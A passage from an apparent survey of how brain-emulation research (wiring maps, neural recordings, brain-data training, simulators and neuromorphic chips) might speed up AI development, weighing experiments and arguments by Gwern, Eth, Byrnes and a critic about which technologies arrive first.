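Some features helped regardless of how Liu tuned the models. Separate dopamine pathways for reward and punishment improved learning, and a developer could try this general idea without copying any particular brain. The circuit that tracks the fly's heading needed its layout to hold a steady signal. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) makes a related distinction for the larva. It attributes the network's overall response to the number and strength of its connections, but attributes the routing of inputs to the exact wiring.

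### Would an AI company want the wiring?

A network built from a fly's wiring diagram can outperform its rewired control and still be of no commercial interest. The one that Cho and colleagues trained uses 25.6 million weights and gets about 7% of small sums wrong. They compared it with only one conventional network, a densely connected one with loops, which scored below chance on the language task and so is a poor stand-in for modern AI. They did not compare the fly's wiring with a transformer.

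Li, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) come closer to a commercial test in *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision*. They built an image network around general features of the fly's visual system, including parallel pathways for light and dark. One of their larger models classified 66.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 69.3% for ResNet18, a small version of a standard 2015 design. The fly-inspired model had a third as many parameters as ResNet18 but used four times as much computation per image (14.8 billion operations against 3.6 billion).

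The fly-inspired network did better on chest X-rays, where a smaller version reached 92.6%, compared with 91.6% for ResNet18, and used about a third of the computation. But Li and colleagues left tests of the individual wiring features to later work, so the fly's wiring may not have contributed to this result.

If somebody found a valuable design in a connectome, money would be available to develop it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in June that Flourish, a company developing brain-inspired AI, had raised $500 million and hoped to use less than a tenth of the power of existing systems. Catalio, one of its investors, employs a co-author of the larval chess study. The funding shows what investors hope for, but it isn't evidence that wiring diagrams will make it possible.

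The fly maps used in these experiments are already public, so their spillover into AI has largely happened or will happen whatever emulation funders do next. A new map would add to it only if it contained a useful design that the existing maps lack. A large map of mammal cortex is the most likely to contain one, because flies have no cortex and MICrONS covers only one cubic millimeter of cortex. Byrnes's argument gives some reason to expect little from such a map, but the insect experiments can't confirm that, and MICrONS is a small sample to judge from.

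## Recordings of brain activity

Emulation researchers need neural recordings as well as wiring diagrams. AI developers could use these recordings as training data to teach a network to imitate the brain's activity. They could also record an animal while it learns and try to work out how its synapses change.

### How researchers record neurons

Electrodes pick up the small voltage changes around a neuron when it spikes. Probes such as Neuropixels carry hundreds of recording sites on a thin silicon needle. They time spikes very precisely but record only neurons close to the needle.

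Calcium imaging covers far more cells. Researchers give the neurons a gene for a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, as it does after a spike, and film the glow through a microscope. Voltage imaging works similarly, but its protein responds to the cell's voltage and can show single spikes.

Functional MRI (fMRI) needs no surgery, so it is the main source of data on human brain activity. It measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity by several seconds. Each measurement covers a small block of tissue that typically contains hundreds of thousands of neurons.

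The table gives the scale and speed that Zanichelli and colleagues report for the first three methods, and typical values for fMRI.

| Method | Largest scale | Speed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes | Several thousand neurons | Milliseconds | Sparse sampling along the needle |
| Calcium imaging | About 1 million neurons (mouse cortex) | 1–30 images per second | Misses single spikes in many cell types |
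| Voltage imaging | Tens of thousands of neurons (zebrafish larva) | Fast enough for spikes | Short recordings |
| fMRI | Whole human brain | One image every 2 seconds or so | Cannot separate neurons |

Nobody has yet recorded single spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Chemical signals are even harder to record, because sensors exist for only a small fraction of the hundreds of signaling molecules that adjust how circuits behave. Recordings also leave causes ambiguous, since two neurons may fire together because one drives the other or because a third drives both. Researchers can test this with optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light, by switching one neuron on and observing the others.

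Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a mammal's brain will remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future, because light scatters in tissue, electrodes displace it, and powered devices heat it. They describe recording 100 million neurons as a key challenge for the coming decade. That would cover a whole mouse brain but only about 0.1% of a human one. The combined size and speed of recordings has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. If the number of neurons alone grew that fast from today's 1 million, it would take about 42 years to reach 86 billion, and physical limits might stop the growth well before then. Recording every cell in a human brain will therefore probably remain infeasible, and researchers emulating one would have to infer most of its neurons' behavior from its structure.

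### Gwern's proposal to imitate brains

AI developers do not need complete recordings. In 2020 Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, replied to Mennen's argument about neurons by proposing "brain imitation learning". Ordinary imitation learning trains a program to copy an expert's actions. Gwern suggested also training networks to copy activity and connection patterns inside the brain.

A photograph's label might contain only the word "dog", but a brain's response to the photograph also reflects which other images the brain treats as similar. Gwern compared training networks on brain data to GPT-3, a language model that had recently shown how much a network could learn from a huge collection of text. Data from many brains might give a network a similarly good starting point, so it would need less training on each new task.

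Gwern also argued that emulation researchers will probably spend decades working up from insects to monkeys to people, collecting a lot of expensive data on the way. Gwern thought it implausible that everyone would wait for the first emulation before training AI on that data. The resulting AI would arrive years or decades before an emulation. It wouldn't be a copy of any particular person, so it would lack whatever safety people expect from an emulation.

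Gwern is surely right that the data will exist before a human emulation does. It is less clear whether a network could learn anything from brain data that it couldn't learn more easily from text, video or human behavior. Several recent experiments test this.

### Monkey recordings as a teacher for a simulated arm

Some of the largest gains come from movement. Kapitonova and Ball (2026), in *Distilling Neural Population Geometry into Transformers and GRUs for Motor Control*, trained networks to move a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles. Their teacher was a set of electrode recordings from the motor cortex of three macaques reaching for targets. During training, each network minimized this quantity:

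reaching error − α × similarity to the monkey's neural activity

The constant α sets the weight given to the similarity. The researchers measured similarity by looking for combinations of artificial units that rose and fell together with combinations of signals from the monkey's neurons. No unit had to match a particular neuron, and the trained network could run without brain data.

Kapitonova and Ball also tried other teachers. One used the monkey's hand position and speed instead of its neural activity. Another used neural activity shuffled so that activity from one reach was paired with a different reach. The table shows the median squared error, in square millimeters, on the targets used for training. A GRU is a type of network with feedback loops.

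| Network and monkey | No teacher | Neural activity | Hand movements | Shuffled activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, monkey 1 | 58.4 | 33.7 | 38.6 | 50.8 |
| GRU, monkey 2 | 60.7 | 26.8 | 38.6 | 50.1 |
| GRU, monkey 3 | 55.6 | 48.4 | 46.6 | 59.1 |
| Transformer, monkey 1 | 24.3 | 12.2 | 9.8 | 39.4 |
| Transformer, monkey 2 | 31.4 | 8.6 | 15.8 | 28.5 |
| Transformer, monkey 3 | 28.2 | 15.9 | 16.8 | 30.1 |

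Neural activity reduced the error by 13–73%, with an average of 46% across the six rows. The poor results with shuffled activity suggest that the match between activity and movement matters. But hand movements alone reduced the error by an average of 39%, and a motion tracker can measure those without surgery. Across all 18 comparisons, including targets left out of training, neural activity gave the lowest error in 10 and hand movements in the other 8.

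In statistical tests that pooled the animals and networks, neural activity did better than hand movements on two of the three sets of targets. The recordings therefore probably contain something the movements don't, though it seems to account for a small part of the benefit. The researchers had also selected the part of the neural activity that best predicted hand position and speed, so it is partly a record of the movement too.

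The recordings also made the GRUs more resistant to noise in their sensory input. However, the recordings were clearly better than hand movements in only one of the three monkeys. Nobody has shown that the method helps a real robot or a large network already trained on many tasks.

### Brain scans as a teacher for speech and language models

Speech models provide a test closer to commercial AI. In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) used fMRI scans of eight people who had each listened to 6.4 hours of stories. They adjusted three speech models to predict the scans from the audio, then tested the models on tasks such as recognizing words and working out what a speaker wanted done. Performance improved on every task except recognizing emotions.

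The controls rule out some simple explanations. Training the models on scans matched to the wrong parts of the story generally made them worse, and giving one model more training on the audio alone made almost no difference. Training them to imitate a speech model about nine times larger usually helped less than training them to imitate the scans.

On the two tasks where brain scans had helped most, the speech model did slightly better when it learned to imitate the internal activity of Llama 2, a 2023 text model, instead. The benefit of the scans also shrank as the speech model got larger, which is a bad sign for their usefulness to leading AI companies.

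In *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, Moussa and Toneva (2025) tuned speech models on combined scans from three people who had each listened to about 16 hours of stories. The tuned models predicted brain activity up to 50% better than before. On the two speech tasks tested, the model improved with more scan data, and with all of the roughly 48 hours it did about as well as a model trained using Llama 2, a text model that anyone can download.

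Other results show that brain resemblance and ability can go together. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) found that models tuned to resemble the brain did better on language tests than a control, while models tuned to resemble it less did worse. The worse scores don't show that scans contain anything missing from text, because removing whatever predicts a listener's brain activity probably removes information about language too. In vision, *Teaching CORnet human fMRI representations for enhanced model-brain alignment* (2025) reports that training an image network on scans made it more brain-like, but this doesn't show that the network became more capable.

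Data on human behavior may also provide some of the information that brain scans do. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) describes Centaur, a version of the language model Llama that researchers trained to match people's behavior in psychology experiments. Although this training included no brain scans, Centaur's internal activity predicted people's scans better than the original model's did.

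### How much brain data could be worth

Lewis, Schwab and Pitkow (2026), in *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?*, worked out why the benefit might fade. They express the value of brain data as the number of extra labeled examples that would reduce a model's error by the same amount. In their simplified model, where every relationship is linear, this value has a ceiling even with unlimited brain data, once the labeled dataset is large:

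*v* = *σ*² × (*d* − *k*)² / (*d* × *m*²)

Here *σ*² is the noise in the labels, *d* is the number of input dimensions, and *k* is the number of dimensions that the recorded brain activity responds to. The misalignment, *m*, measures how much the task depends on features missing from the recordings.

Lewis and colleagues' fMRI example has *d* = 4,096, *k* = 410 and *m* = 0.05. If *σ*² is 1, the ceiling is about 1.3 million labeled examples. A developer with 1.3 million examples could then match one with 2.6 million, a saving of 50%. The saving would be 1% with 130 million examples and 0.1% with 1.3 billion. Doubling the misalignment would cut the ceiling to a quarter.

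The formula also implies that brain data helps by showing which input features a model can ignore, and that it gives no lasting advantage on the features the brain responds to. Ignoring irrelevant features could make a model more robust when they change.

Cost is another obstacle. In one of their examples, brain data stops being worth collecting once a brain measurement costs 20 times as much as a label. If someone earning $15 an hour could label images as fast as a scanner measured responses to them, the scanner would have to cost less than $300 an hour. Many research scanners cost more than that.

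Real brains and AI models are far from linear, so these numbers aren't conclusive. The formula does fit the experiments fairly well, since brain data has helped small models and its benefit to speech models shrank as the models grew. It also suggests that Gwern's proposal is most likely to work on tasks that brains do well and for which other training data is scarce. Fine control of a robot's hands might be such a task, but language and programming probably aren't, because developers already have vast amounts of text and can check programs automatically.

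Gwern's comparison with GPT-3 also requires a lot of brain data. *OmniMouse* (2026) describes one of the largest collections of single-neuron recordings, with over 2.3 million neurons from 73 mice. The collection contains 150 billion tokens, or units of training data, whereas developers have trained language models on more than 10 trillion tokens of text. A token of neural activity isn't equivalent to a token of text, but *BrainWideBench* (2026) gives a reason to expect slower gains from adding more recordings. They differ between animals and sessions, which makes it hard to train a network on patterns that hold across all of them.

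Gwern describes the same difficulty in *Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads*. One mouse may supply recordings of single neurons, another its overall electrical activity and a third its wiring, while some brain regions have almost no data. Gwern proposes training one network on all of it, with each measurement labeled by animal and brain region, so that the network can fill gaps in one brain using data from others. This is meant to reduce how much of a person's brain must be scanned to emulate it. If that worked, pooling brain data could speed up emulation considerably, whatever its effect on AI.

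### A foundation model of mouse visual cortex

The most successful network of this kind so far predicts the activity of neurons. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice watching videos. They trained the shared part of their network on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight of the mice. For each new mouse, they kept that part fixed and fitted only the parts specific to that animal.

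The accuracy score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses, adjusted for noise in the recordings so that a perfect model would score 1. Models trained from scratch needed over 60 minutes of recording from a new mouse to pass 0.65 in every animal tested, while the shared network needed less than 30. The shared network also predicted responses to moving dots and other patterns that were not in its training videos. It could also predict a neuron's anatomical type and some of its connections from the neuron's behavior.

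The achievements that Wang and colleagues highlight all concern the brain. Their network uses standard AI parts, including convolutions and an LSTM, and they attribute most of its improvement over earlier models to more data. AI has helped neuroscience here, but there is no sign yet that the work has helped AI. The network is a simulation rather than an emulation, but it could still help emulation researchers learn how structure relates to function.

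A good predictor of brain activity could benefit AI indirectly because it can generate artificial recordings for any number of images, which would be much cheaper than showing them all to a mouse. Kapitonova and Ball cite a 2019 experiment that used an earlier predictor of mouse visual cortex to make an image network more robust. However, Lewis and colleagues warn that some gains of this kind may come from filtering out fine detail in the images, which an engineer can do without mouse data.

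### Recording an animal while it learns

Recordings could help AI more by revealing update rules than by giving networks brain activity to imitate. An update rule might improve how a network learns anything, whereas imitation gives it some of what one brain has learned.

Suppose one neuron fires 10 milliseconds before another on two occasions, and the animal gets a reward only after the first. Under STDP, the synapse between them should strengthen both times. Under a three-factor rule, which also needs a reward signal, it should strengthen only the first time. An experimenter who measured the synapse after each occasion could tell the two rules apart. A wiring map made a week later would show only a slightly larger synapse, which fits either rule.

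With enough measurements like these, researchers might not have to guess the right learning rule in advance. Software could adjust a general formula until it predicted how the synapses changed, and AI developers could try that formula immediately. Recordings of learning could therefore produce much more spillover than a static map, if the rule were better than the ones developers already use.

A static map can still help when researchers combine it with other evidence. Januszewski and Jain describe a 2026 study that did this for a hindbrain circuit that predicts sensory signals in the elephantnose fish. They call the result the most complete mechanistic model yet of learning in a vertebrate brain. But the circuit resembles the cerebellum, and AI developers would be more interested in how the cortex learns.

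Nobody can yet make the necessary measurements across a large circuit in the cortex. A cube of mouse cortex a tenth of a millimeter wide contains about 500,000 synapses, each usually less than a thousandth of a millimeter across, and the living brain moves with every heartbeat and breath. Researchers can image the same synapses repeatedly for weeks, but only a small, specially labeled share of them, and a synapse's size is only a rough guide to its strength.

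The experimenter also has to know when the neurons on both sides of each synapse fired. Calcium imaging at 30 images per second leaves 33 milliseconds between images, which is longer than the roughly 20-millisecond window in which spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) strengthens a synapse. Electrodes are fast enough but unlikely to record both neurons of a chosen pair.

Recordings can also be too short to capture learning. The MICrONS team recorded 14 sessions averaging 42 minutes, or about 10 hours in total, and completed them as quickly as it could before preserving the brain. An animal can take days to learn a skill, and much of the change may happen during sleep or between sessions. Researchers can follow the same cell bodies for weeks and watch their responses change, which rules out some update rules but leaves many others possible.

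### Eth's case for probes inside living brains

Better probes might solve some of these problems. In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Daniel Eth, then at Yale University, argued that nanoscale neural probes would favor emulation over brain-inspired AI. These devices don't yet exist, but they would measure activity inside living cells and synapses across large circuits.

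Dendrites and axons process information as well as carrying it, and neurons communicate through about 10 common neurotransmitters and some 200 less common signaling molecules. Eth thinks that an emulation has to reproduce much of this, and that measurements in dead tissue or a dish won't show how it works in a living brain. Emulation therefore probably needs probes that record activity in living brains. Brain-inspired AI probably doesn't need them, because it requires only general principles and its designers can fill gaps with their own algorithms.

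Eth's first premise, that emulation needs such probes, is plausible but far from certain. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that scans of preserved brains, together with laboratory experiments on neurons, could supply enough detail. Zanichelli and colleagues' plan to infer activity from structure wouldn't need probes either. If either approach works, probes might make emulation easier but wouldn't be essential.

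The second premise is probably true, but it matters less than it seems to, because a tool can speed up the development of a technology that doesn't require it. Eth acknowledges that the probes would greatly benefit neuroscience, which brain-inspired AI draws on. A probe that could follow synapses in a living brain would be the ideal instrument for discovering how the cortex learns, and that knowledge might be all an AI developer needs from the probe.

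Eth also concedes that probes would help brain-inspired AI relative to AI built from scratch. This is serious because Eth agrees with Bostrom that brain-inspired AI is more dangerous than either emulation or AI built from scratch. But Eth argues that emulation and brain-inspired AI will probably arrive fairly close together because they rely on similar research, whereas AI built from scratch could arrive at a very different time. Giving emulation a few years' advantage over brain-inspired AI is therefore more likely to change which arrives first than giving brain-inspired AI a similar advantage over AI built from scratch.

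The reply works only if the first race really is closer. Suppose probes would bring emulation forward by 10 years and brain-inspired AI by 5. With invented arrival dates, the outcome could go either way:

| | Emulation | Brain-inspired AI | AI built from scratch | First to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close race, without probes | 2053 | 2050 | 2070 | Brain-inspired AI |
| Close race, with probes | 2043 | 2045 | 2070 | Emulation |
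| Distant emulation, without probes | 2080 | 2050 | 2047 | AI built from scratch |
| Distant emulation, with probes | 2070 | 2045 | 2047 | Brain-inspired AI |

In the second case, the probes would lead to the outcome Eth most wants to avoid. Even if human emulation and brain-inspired AI rely on similar research, they could still arrive at different times, because human emulation also needs a detailed scan of a whole human brain and a way to turn that scan into a working model. Nobody has yet turned a scan into a working model even for a roundworm.

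Progress since 2017 makes a third case more likely, in which AI built from scratch arrives long before the others and probes don't change the order. Probes could still make AI built from scratch arrive sooner. Eth treats it and brain-inspired AI as separate competitors, but if probes revealed a useful learning rule in the brain soon enough, a company with a powerful conventional model could add that rule to it.

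## Simulation software and hardware

To emulate a brain, researchers have to turn brain maps and recordings into a running model. This requires simulators that can handle billions of neurons, and may require neuromorphic hardware to run them efficiently. Researchers also have to estimate values that nobody has measured, such as the exact strength of each synapse, and they increasingly use machine learning to do it. AI developers would learn little about how intelligence works from better simulators and chips, but they might learn more from the models fitted this way.

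### The computing budget

The cost of simulating a brain depends on how much detail the model includes. Zanichelli and colleagues give figures for a moderately detailed model, which splits each neuron into five connected sections and lets each synapse weaken or strengthen briefly with use. It leaves out long-term learning. The simulator moves forward in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, or 10,000 steps for each second of brain time. A synapse takes about 8 arithmetic operations per step and a neuron about 345:

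- 170 trillion synapses × 80,000 operations per second = 1.36 × 10¹⁹
- 86 billion neurons × 3.45 million operations per second = 0.03 × 10¹⁹

The total is about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, and synapses account for 98% of it.

When a simulator updates every synapse every 0.1 milliseconds, almost all of the updates are unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire only about one to five times a second. If a neuron fires once in a second, its outgoing synapses have nothing new to process in 9,999 of the 10,000 steps. An event-driven simulator updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. It can then calculate the synapse's current state directly, because that state fades along a known curve between spikes. For example, if a quantity at the synapse starts at 1 and fades with a time constant of 200 milliseconds, and the next spike arrives after 300 milliseconds, the simulator calculates e^(−1.5),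 or 0.22, once instead of updating the quantity 3,000 times.

Each of these updates takes about 100 operations. At one spike per second, the computation for all the synapses falls 800-fold, from 1.36 × 10¹⁹ operations per second to 1.7 × 10¹⁶. The neurons still need updating at every step, so the total is about 3.2 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, which is about 44 times less than before. The real reduction would be smaller, perhaps 20- to 35-fold, because the chips also have to look up where each spike goes and send many spikes to other chips.

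Memory then becomes the limit. Storing a synapse's state, including which neuron it feeds, takes about 16 bytes, so 170 trillion synapses need about 2.7 million gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory and can move 3,350 gigabytes a second in or out of it, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of AI chips. The table shows how many H100s simulating a human brain in real time would take, for each resource that could be the limit.

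| Resource | Updating every synapse at every step | Updating synapses only when spikes arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 207,000 | 4,700 |
| Moving data to and from memory | 8.1 million | 11,000–32,000 |
| Memory capacity | 34,000 | 34,000 |

The event-driven simulator does far less arithmetic and moves far less data, but it must still store every synapse, including idle ones. Adding long-term learning would roughly double the memory each synapse needs, and so roughly double the values in the bottom row.

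Real simulations still fall well short of this. In 2013 a team used Japan's K computer to simulate 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses. Gizmodo reported that the computer's 82,944 processors needed about 40 minutes to simulate one second of activity. In 2024 researchers simulated 50 times as many neurons, 86 billion in simplified form, on 14,000 graphics processors. Each second of activity took about two minutes, which is 20 times faster. A single graphics processor can now run a much smaller model, that of an insect's entire nervous system.

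### Why faster simulators would do little for AI

A transformer mostly multiplies large, dense matrices. An H100 has special circuits for this and can perform about 990 trillion arithmetic operations per second with them. Brain simulators can't use those circuits, so they are limited to about 130 trillion at the same numerical precision.

Graphics processors are poorly suited to the scattered updates involved in simulating spikes and in local learning rules such as STDP. Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* that the processor's threads run in lockstep and that its memory is fastest when it reads long runs of neighboring numbers. A single spike may affect thousands of synapses in different parts of memory. Transformers don't have this problem, so a faster way to deliver spikes wouldn't help them.

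Memory is a better candidate for spillover because it limits AI too. When a language model writes text for one user, the H100's matrix circuits sit mostly idle while the model's weights arrive from memory. A cheap way to reduce this delay would help both fields, but AI companies are already spending heavily on the problem. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* reports that OpenAI agreed in January 2026 to spend over $10 billion on computing from Cerebras, whose chips keep a model's weights next to the processing circuits. An emulation project's budget would make no noticeable difference to that effort.

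So far, simulators have benefited from AI more than they have contributed to it. Zanichelli and colleagues credit much of the simulators' recent progress to graphics processors and to automatic differentiation, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the result. Deep learning made both widely available and routine to use.

### Running AI on neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips avoid some of these problems by storing each neuron's state beside the circuits that update it and doing work only when a spike or other signal arrives. This design suits brain simulation well. Darwin Monkey, a Chinese machine with 960 such chips, has over 2 billion neurons and 100 billion synapses and uses about 2,000 watts. About 1,700 of these machines would match the number of synapses in a human brain and draw 3.4 megawatts, whereas 34,000 H100s at full power would draw about 24 megawatts.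 This comparison overstates Darwin Monkey's advantage if its synapses are simpler than an emulation needs.

The same chips may also be useful for running AI. In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted a small language model for Intel's research chip. The model's weights can take only three values (negative, zero or positive), so it needs no matrix multiplication. By their preliminary estimates, it generated text about three times as fast as an ordinary model of similar size on a small Nvidia processor, using half the energy. It was less accurate, averaging 39.6% on six language tests, compared with 51.1% for Qwen2-500M, one of the ordinary models. Most of that gap is probably due to training, since a transformer trained the same way scored only 41.1%.

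Richter and colleagues trained the same model to set most of its internal signals to zero, because an event-driven chip can skip zeros. This removed about 80% of the multiplications and lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. For reading a 500-token prompt (a token is a word or part of one), they project 37 times the speed of Qwen2 and a sixteenth of the energy. For an 8,000-token prompt, the projected advantage shrinks to 6 times the speed and a quarter of the energy, because the Nvidia processor handles long prompts more efficiently. The team calculated these figures from earlier measurements and did not run the new version on the chip.

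Two other experiments show how much the hardware matters. *SymbolicLight V1* (2026) reports that a spiking language model ran on an ordinary graphics processor at a quarter of the speed of a similar-sized GPT-2, an older transformer. Its successor, *SymbolicLight V2* (2026), ran on a reconfigurable chip configured for it and beat the same model on a much newer graphics processor. The table shows results for writing text.

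| Model and chip | Compared with | Tokens per second | Joules per token | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without matrix multiplication, Loihi 2 | Qwen2-500M, small Nvidia processor | 41.5 vs 14.0 | 0.41 vs 0.79 | Preliminary estimate |
| Same model with most signals at zero, Loihi 2 | Qwen2-500M, small Nvidia processor | 224 vs 14.0 | 0.08 vs 0.79 | Projection |
| SymbolicLight V1, graphics processor | GPT-2, same processor | 22.8 vs 91.5 | 2.85 vs 0.91 | Measured speed, rough energy estimate |
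| SymbolicLight V2, reconfigurable chip | Same model, graphics processor | 643 vs 407 | 0.04 vs 0.40 | Measured with different sensors |

The ninefold energy saving in the last row is probably too generous. The reconfigurable chip used whole-number arithmetic, while the graphics processor used 32-bit decimals and was not in its most energy-efficient setting. Any graphics processor also looks inefficient when it runs a small model for one user, because much of the processor is unused, as *Eventprop training for efficient neuromorphic applications* (2025) notes. AI companies avoid this waste by serving many users at once, so they would save less energy by switching to the reconfigurable chip.

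Scale is the larger obstacle. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* finds that no neuromorphic chip can run a leading language model, and that the largest spiking language models are hundreds or thousands of times smaller. It predicts that the chips will be useful mainly for small models in low-power devices. *Modern Neuromorphic AI* (2026) describes research on neuromorphic chips as still fairly separate from mainstream AI. It also notes that ordinary models have independently moved toward the same efficiency by using signals of as few as 4 bits, which narrows the remaining gap.

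Brain simulation motivated some early neuromorphic machines. *Energy efficient brain simulator outperforms supercomputers* (2013) presents Neurogrid, which could simulate a million neurons in real time. Most current work, including that of Intel, IBM and BrainChip, aims at efficient AI instead. BrainChip has raised money to run a language model with 1.2 billion parameters entirely on a small device. If neuromorphic chips speed up AI, it will probably be because of commercial demand. An emulation funder could still contribute by paying for a general-purpose chip, but a chip built around biologically detailed synapses would be of little use outside emulation.

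### Filling in what nobody has measured

A simulator needs a value for every parameter in the model. Modelers can take some values from measurements. In mouse cortex, researchers found in 2021 that a synapse's size predicts its strength, so a scan can supply a rough estimate of strength. To set the rest, modelers run the model, compare its activity with a recording, adjust the values to reduce the difference, and repeat. Automatic differentiation lets them adjust very large numbers of values at once.

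Models with different parameter values can fit the same recording. Suppose a neuron's response is its synapse's strength multiplied by its own excitability, and the recorded response is 6. One model could set the strength to 2 and the excitability to 3, and another could set them to 1 and 6. If learning later raises the strength by 1, the first model predicts a response of 9 and the second predicts 12. An experimenter could determine which model is correct by stimulating the neuron directly, but nobody can do that for every neuron in a mammal's brain.

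In 2026, the critic who debated reward theory with Byrnes argued against emulation research partly because of this problem. Some features of the brain will be much harder to measure than others, and researchers under pressure to produce something that works will be tempted to fill the gaps by training. But many algorithms other than the brain's can do the same job, and it is much easier to measure whether a model is useful than whether it works as a person does. Training will therefore tend to make the model more capable without making it more human. The critic imagines an emulation that behaves like its original for 30 seconds and then drifts, because training found learning rules that differ from human ones.

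On this view, researchers who fill gaps in an emulation remove the human motives that were supposed to make it safe, and they also show AI companies how to combine pieces of a brain with machine learning. A company could then take an unfinished model of a mouse's cortex, make it many times larger and train it for profit.

Some supporters of emulation do plan to work this way. A commenter on one of Byrnes's posts described a proposal for "lo-fi uploading", which would surround a mouse with cameras and sensors and train a network to behave exactly like it. A second network would then learn to predict the first one's parameters from brain scans. The commenter added that this doesn't strictly require neuroscience, although neuroscience would help in choosing the network's design. Schons, who supports emulation for other reasons, also hopes that accurate brain models will reveal nature's computational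 solutions "so that we might deploy them elsewhere."

### What worm and fly models learned from training

Models of small animals already combine biology with training, so they offer a limited test of the critic's argument. BAAIWorm, which researchers at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and their colleagues published in 2024, simulates 136 of the roundworm's neurons and a body that wriggles toward food. Eon Systems, a company that works on brain emulation, connected a model of the whole fruit fly brain to a simulated body in 2026. In 2024, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues trained a model of the fly's visual system to detect motion.

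| Model | From biology | From training or engineering |
|---|---|---|
| BAAIWorm | Wiring, and the shapes and electrical properties of neurons | Connection strengths, and the link from neurons to muscles |
| Eon's fly: brain | Wiring, and a prediction of whether each neuron excites or inhibits | One overall setting for synapse strength |
| Eon's fly: body | Anatomy | Choice of neurons that command each behavior, and a ready-made movement controller |
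| Fly visual system | Wiring and cell types | Synapse strengths and neuron properties |

The goal of the training matters more than the amount. BAAIWorm's builders adjusted its connections until its neurons' activity rose and fell together as it does in recordings of real worms. This makes the model more like the animal, so the critic's argument applies only weakly. The argument applies more strongly to the muscle link, which the builders trained to produce the right movements, because a real worm's nerves and muscles may produce those movements in another way.

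Eon's brain model involved almost no training, which makes it the best evidence for copying a brain. But engineers chose a few of its output neurons to start behaviors such as walking and grooming, and the controller computed the detailed leg movements. A viewer could easily credit the emulated brain with skills that came from the controller.

The visual model is the most direct test, because its builders trained it on a task and not on recordings. Many of its simulated cells responded much as real fly cells do in published experiments, although the critic's argument suggests that training should have produced an unbiological solution. The wiring evidently ruled out many of the alternatives. This is good evidence that training can make a model more faithful when the map is complete and the task is one the animal performs. However, success at a task does not prove the model correct, since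 Liu found that a mirror image of the fly's wiring could do almost as well.

None of these models has given AI developers a useful new method, but they also don't learn from experience. BAAIWorm's connections, for example, stay fixed while it runs. The critic is mainly worried about update rules, especially those of the human cortex. A project that lacked those rules might train a substitute until its model learned new tasks as quickly as people do. AI companies would want the result even if it didn't closely resemble human learning. Fitting the strength of a fly's synapses carries no comparable risk.

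### Byrnes's reply and the game of Pong

Byrnes shares much of the critic's concern about emulation projects, but thinks that nobody will emulate a human brain without understanding it. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, he contrasts two imaginary programs and expects only the second kind to work. The first is an enormous list of neurons, each with a code number, measured properties and connections. The second is readable software with parts named "value function" and "prediction error", and its builders load one person's memories into it from a scan.

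His biological examples show why. Nursing mothers release the hormone oxytocin in pulses because certain neurons in the hypothalamus fire together every few minutes. Researchers knew what they were trying to explain, and the neurons were unusually easy to reach, but it still took decades to build a model that reproduced the pulses from the behavior of single cells. The neurons turned out to release chemicals from their dendrites, which normally receive signals. Another example is an animal learning to avoid a food it ate hours before getting sick. The relevant neurons keep a chemical trace of a new taste for three to eight hours, so a laboratory that tested them for a few seconds at a time would miss the mechanism.

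Byrnes also argues from how much computing power simulation needs, using the 1972 arcade game Pong as an example. The original machine had circuits but no microprocessor or software, so a faithful copy has to simulate the circuits. In an update to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes cites a program that simulates every transistor in very old games. The fastest computers could not run Pong at full speed that way, but someone who understood the game could write a version in an afternoon that runs on almost any computer.

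The example is weaker than it sounds because Byrnes's source is a 2011 article, which describes the computers of that time. Ten Cold Hot Dogs (2022), a member of the online forum MetaFilter, shared a later simulation of Pong's circuits, though it may not model every transistor. The 2011 article has a better example, in which a programmer struggled to make a perfectly faithful copy of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 game console, run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz computer. Less exact copies had run well on 25-megahertz computers in the 1990s. Perfect fidelity therefore needed about 120 times the clock speed, and most players would hardly have noticed the difference.

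Both examples show that copying without understanding takes a lot of work, but not that it is impossible. Hobbyists have photographed the processor of an early Atari console under a microscope, traced its 3,510 transistors much as connectomics researchers trace neurons, and simulated them accurately enough to play the original games. They didn't need to know how the games worked, but they did need to know how a transistor works, and one simple model covers nearly all of the transistors. Neurons are harder to copy mainly because they differ so much and keep changing, so Byrnes's case is stronger when it relies on oxytocin and taste than when it relies on Pong.

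If Byrnes is right, the critic should worry less about companies stealing a brain model that nobody understands and more about the theory an emulation project would have to develop. Byrnes accepts this, and would prefer an emulation that nobody could interpret, because changing it would probably just break it. Anyone with readable software could enlarge the cortex tenfold or replace a person's drives with a desire to raise a company's share price. He guesses that, once such methods became public, emulations would exist for at most a couple of years before somebody built brain-like AI that wasn't a copy of any particular person.

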